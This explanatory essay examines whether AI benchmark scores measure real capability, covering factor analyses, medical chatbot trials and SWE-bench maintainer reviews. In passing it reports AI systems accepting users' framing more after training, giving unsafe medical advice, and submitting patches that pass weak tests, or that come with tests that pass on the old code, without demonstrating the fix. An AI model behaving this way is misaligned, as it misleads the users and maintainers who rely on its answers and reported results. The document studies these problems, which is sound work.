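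In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first loads on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgment, and the third on keeping track of several steps. The third appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion caused by model size.

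The results support a weaker conclusion. Kearns also fitted a model that used the converted scores but left size out, and its largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Converting the scores to an S-shaped curve had therefore broken up the dominant factor before size was added. Size also explained only 47% of the dominant factor's variation, so that factor was not simply a measure of size. Adding size improved the AIC and BIC, which weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but made the overall fit slightly worse.

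To test prediction, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to estimate how it depends on those capabilities, and tried to predict the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Capabilities from principal components | 1.473 |
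| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A more sensitive subtask-by-subtask comparison of the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One subtask, working out when someone could have been somewhere, accounts for 70% of the total difference. The structured model's advantage over model size alone is much larger.

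Kearns calls the left-out subtasks out-of-distribution benchmarks, but they all come from one multiple-choice benchmark. Predicting one from the others is easier than predicting how well a model will do on written answers, let alone on real work tasks. The structured model is a sensible way to formulate the problem, but the evidence that it predicts better than its closest rival is weak.

### Shared training

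Models have more in common than size. Many entries on public leaderboards are slightly modified copies of the same few models. If one popular model's training data included items from two benchmarks, all its copies would probably do well on both, and the benchmarks would correlate for a reason unrelated to any capability. Developers who train for a whole set of well-known benchmarks at once would produce the same pattern.

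Ilić and Gignac reduced their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant models. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results, so the remaining 4,395 provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would. Keeping one model per family would help, but it would not remove influences that nearly all families share, such as training on the same public web pages.

Comparing the same model before and after training avoids much of this. If two scores reflect the same capability, training that improves one should usually improve the other. When it doesn't, that is evidence against a shared capability, even if the scores correlate across models.

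De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, ran an experiment of this kind on moral judgment. They took dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight arguments about each one. The model then compared its arguments in pairs, and training rewarded it for writing the kind it had preferred. They hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better, and tested it on three benchmarks not used in training.

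| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous case when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the way a user frames a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's verdicts became about twice as consistent, but its judgment did not improve. It became more willing to accept a user's premises, and this increase also appeared when a larger model rescored the same answers. Its tendency to side with whichever party to the conflict told the story hardly changed. A researcher who had used stable verdicts as a sign of sound moral judgment would have reported an improvement.

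A simpler intervention, putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, separated the measures even further. The model then changed its verdict in only 2.1% of reordered cases but accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt.

The consistency did not extend to judging other people's arguments, where the trained model reversed its preference after a change of order more often than before (38.5% against 29.9%). These results come from one small model, and the team trained each version only once, so the exact sizes of the effects may not carry over to other models. One clear case is still enough to show that a model can have one of the two properties without the other.

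### Medical chatbots and their users

Agreement between tests can't show that a high score is useful. If the claim is that a chatbot can help people decide whether to see a doctor, the natural check is to have people use it and look at what they decide.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios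 directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a model's help | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group, which used a search engine, chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a chatbot. The control group also had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition, even though the chatbot's model could name one about 95% of the time.

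In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when tested alone. Fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one, so people often left out a relevant condition that a model had suggested.

Part of the first loss came from users. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out necessary information. But people at home don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions. A model that doesn't ask lacks a skill the job requires. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

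Users can't fairly be blamed for most of the second loss, because nothing in the conversations made the correct suggestions easy to recognize. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users chose only a little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

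The models' own limits matter more for the choice between staying at home and calling an ambulance. Even when given the whole scenario, they were right only 56.3% of the time on average, so many people would have received the wrong advice even with perfect communication.

To test whether a benchmark could have predicted this, the team collected 236 questions that matched the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores on a scenario's topic were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on that scenario. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while people scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

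This comparison is mainly across topics, with roughly two dozen exam questions for each, so chance alone would make a moderate relationship hard to detect. Three models are also too few to show whether a model with a higher MedQA score helps its users more. The trial is strong evidence against using an exam score to predict how often patients will get the right answer, but weak evidence about whether the exam ranks models correctly.

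Replacing the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, didn't solve the problem. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results in a scenario did not predict how real people would do at that task. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

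The choice of simulator can also affect scores on customer-service tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Other evidence also indicates that the models account for part of the medical gap. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 chatbot answers to questions of the kind patients ask, so the results don't depend on whether users understood the answers. Depending on the chatbot, the physicians rated between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers problematic and between 5% and 13% unsafe.

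The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its models are far behind those people use now. Current models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but higher exam scores would not show this, because the exam gives the model all the relevant facts at once. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argued for the general principle in a position paper, *Medical large language model benchmarks should prioritize construct validity*. Applying this principle to a chatbot that advises the public would mean testing it with members of the public.

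### Patches that pass the tests

A similar comparison can be made in software, where no patient is involved. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that users and developers reported in open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patch passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the project.

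For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before.

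METR uses that 68% to adjust for how strict and how variable the reviewers were. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores from the automated tests after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. METR summarizes this as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

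The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. It isn't large enough to eliminate the gap, but the gap's size is known less precisely than the decimal place implies.

How to interpret the gap depends on why maintainers rejected the patches. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and the automated tests were too weak to catch this. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. This second kind of rejection is consistent with the claim that a model can fix bugs, but not with the claim that it can take over a developer's work.

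METR does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. The 24 points therefore measure how far scores from that period overstated unaided, first-attempt work, and they are not a valid correction to the scores of current models.

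The benchmark has since lost much of its standing for other reasons. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because of flawed tests and contamination, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. By July, OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

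Some of the broken tasks lower scores by rejecting correct patches, for example by requiring a detail missing from the instructions, while others raise scores by accepting incomplete patches. The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of its tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and passing those is poor evidence of skill.

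Newer benchmarks are meant to include the maintainer's judgment in the score. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers defined what would make a patch mergeable in their own projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each patch gets points on a weighted list of criteria and scores zero if it fails any essential one. This score is closer to a maintainer's decision than test results are, but it is still a rubric score, so 40% does not mean that projects would merge 40% of the patches. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how the field measures coding agents.

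Another approach is to simulate the workplace. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that puts agents in an imaginary software company. The requirements for each of the 101 assignments are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

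Strict scoring may explain part of the gap between those two figures. Missing one requirement fails the whole assignment, just as one illegal move ruins a long Tower of Hanoi solution. If each assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each requirement with a probability of 63%, it would complete only about 6% of assignments. The low figure may partly reflect difficulty getting information from colleagues, which the benchmark is meant to test. The simulated colleagues may also differ from real ones as much as the simulated patients did.

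### Is a merge the right standard?

Real projects have merged thousands of patches from coding agents, so researchers can study actual merge decisions instead of hypothetical ones, although these decisions are also an imperfect standard.

Reviewers respond to who wrote a patch as well as to what it does. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers on how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed all automated checks. For changes that reorganize code without changing its behavior, 146 respondents gave a lower rating when an AI had written the change, and 21 gave a higher one. That caution may be reasonable, since a human author can usually answer questions about the code later. But it means that part of any gap between test scores and real merges comes from how reviewers respond to AI authorship. METR's blind review excludes this effect.

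Some rejections of proposed code changes provide no evidence about the code itself. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. The maintainers closed most of them without comment, and closed some because the project objects to AI-written contributions on principle.

A maintainer's decision to merge a patch can be just as uninformative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that agents claimed would make software faster. Past merge rates and track records did more to explain which patches maintainers merged than anything in the patches themselves. When a merged patch included a test, the test usually also passed on the old, slow code, so it couldn't show that the patch worked.

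A merged patch may still need fixing later. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged patches from five coding agents and 5,044 human patches from the same projects and period. The odds that a patch later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' patches. In 69.6% of cases, the same agent wrote the fix, so people don't necessarily have to do the extra repairs. Because of these repairs, a study that counts merges will rate agents somewhat too highly, although reviewers' reluctance to accept AI-written code lowers the count.
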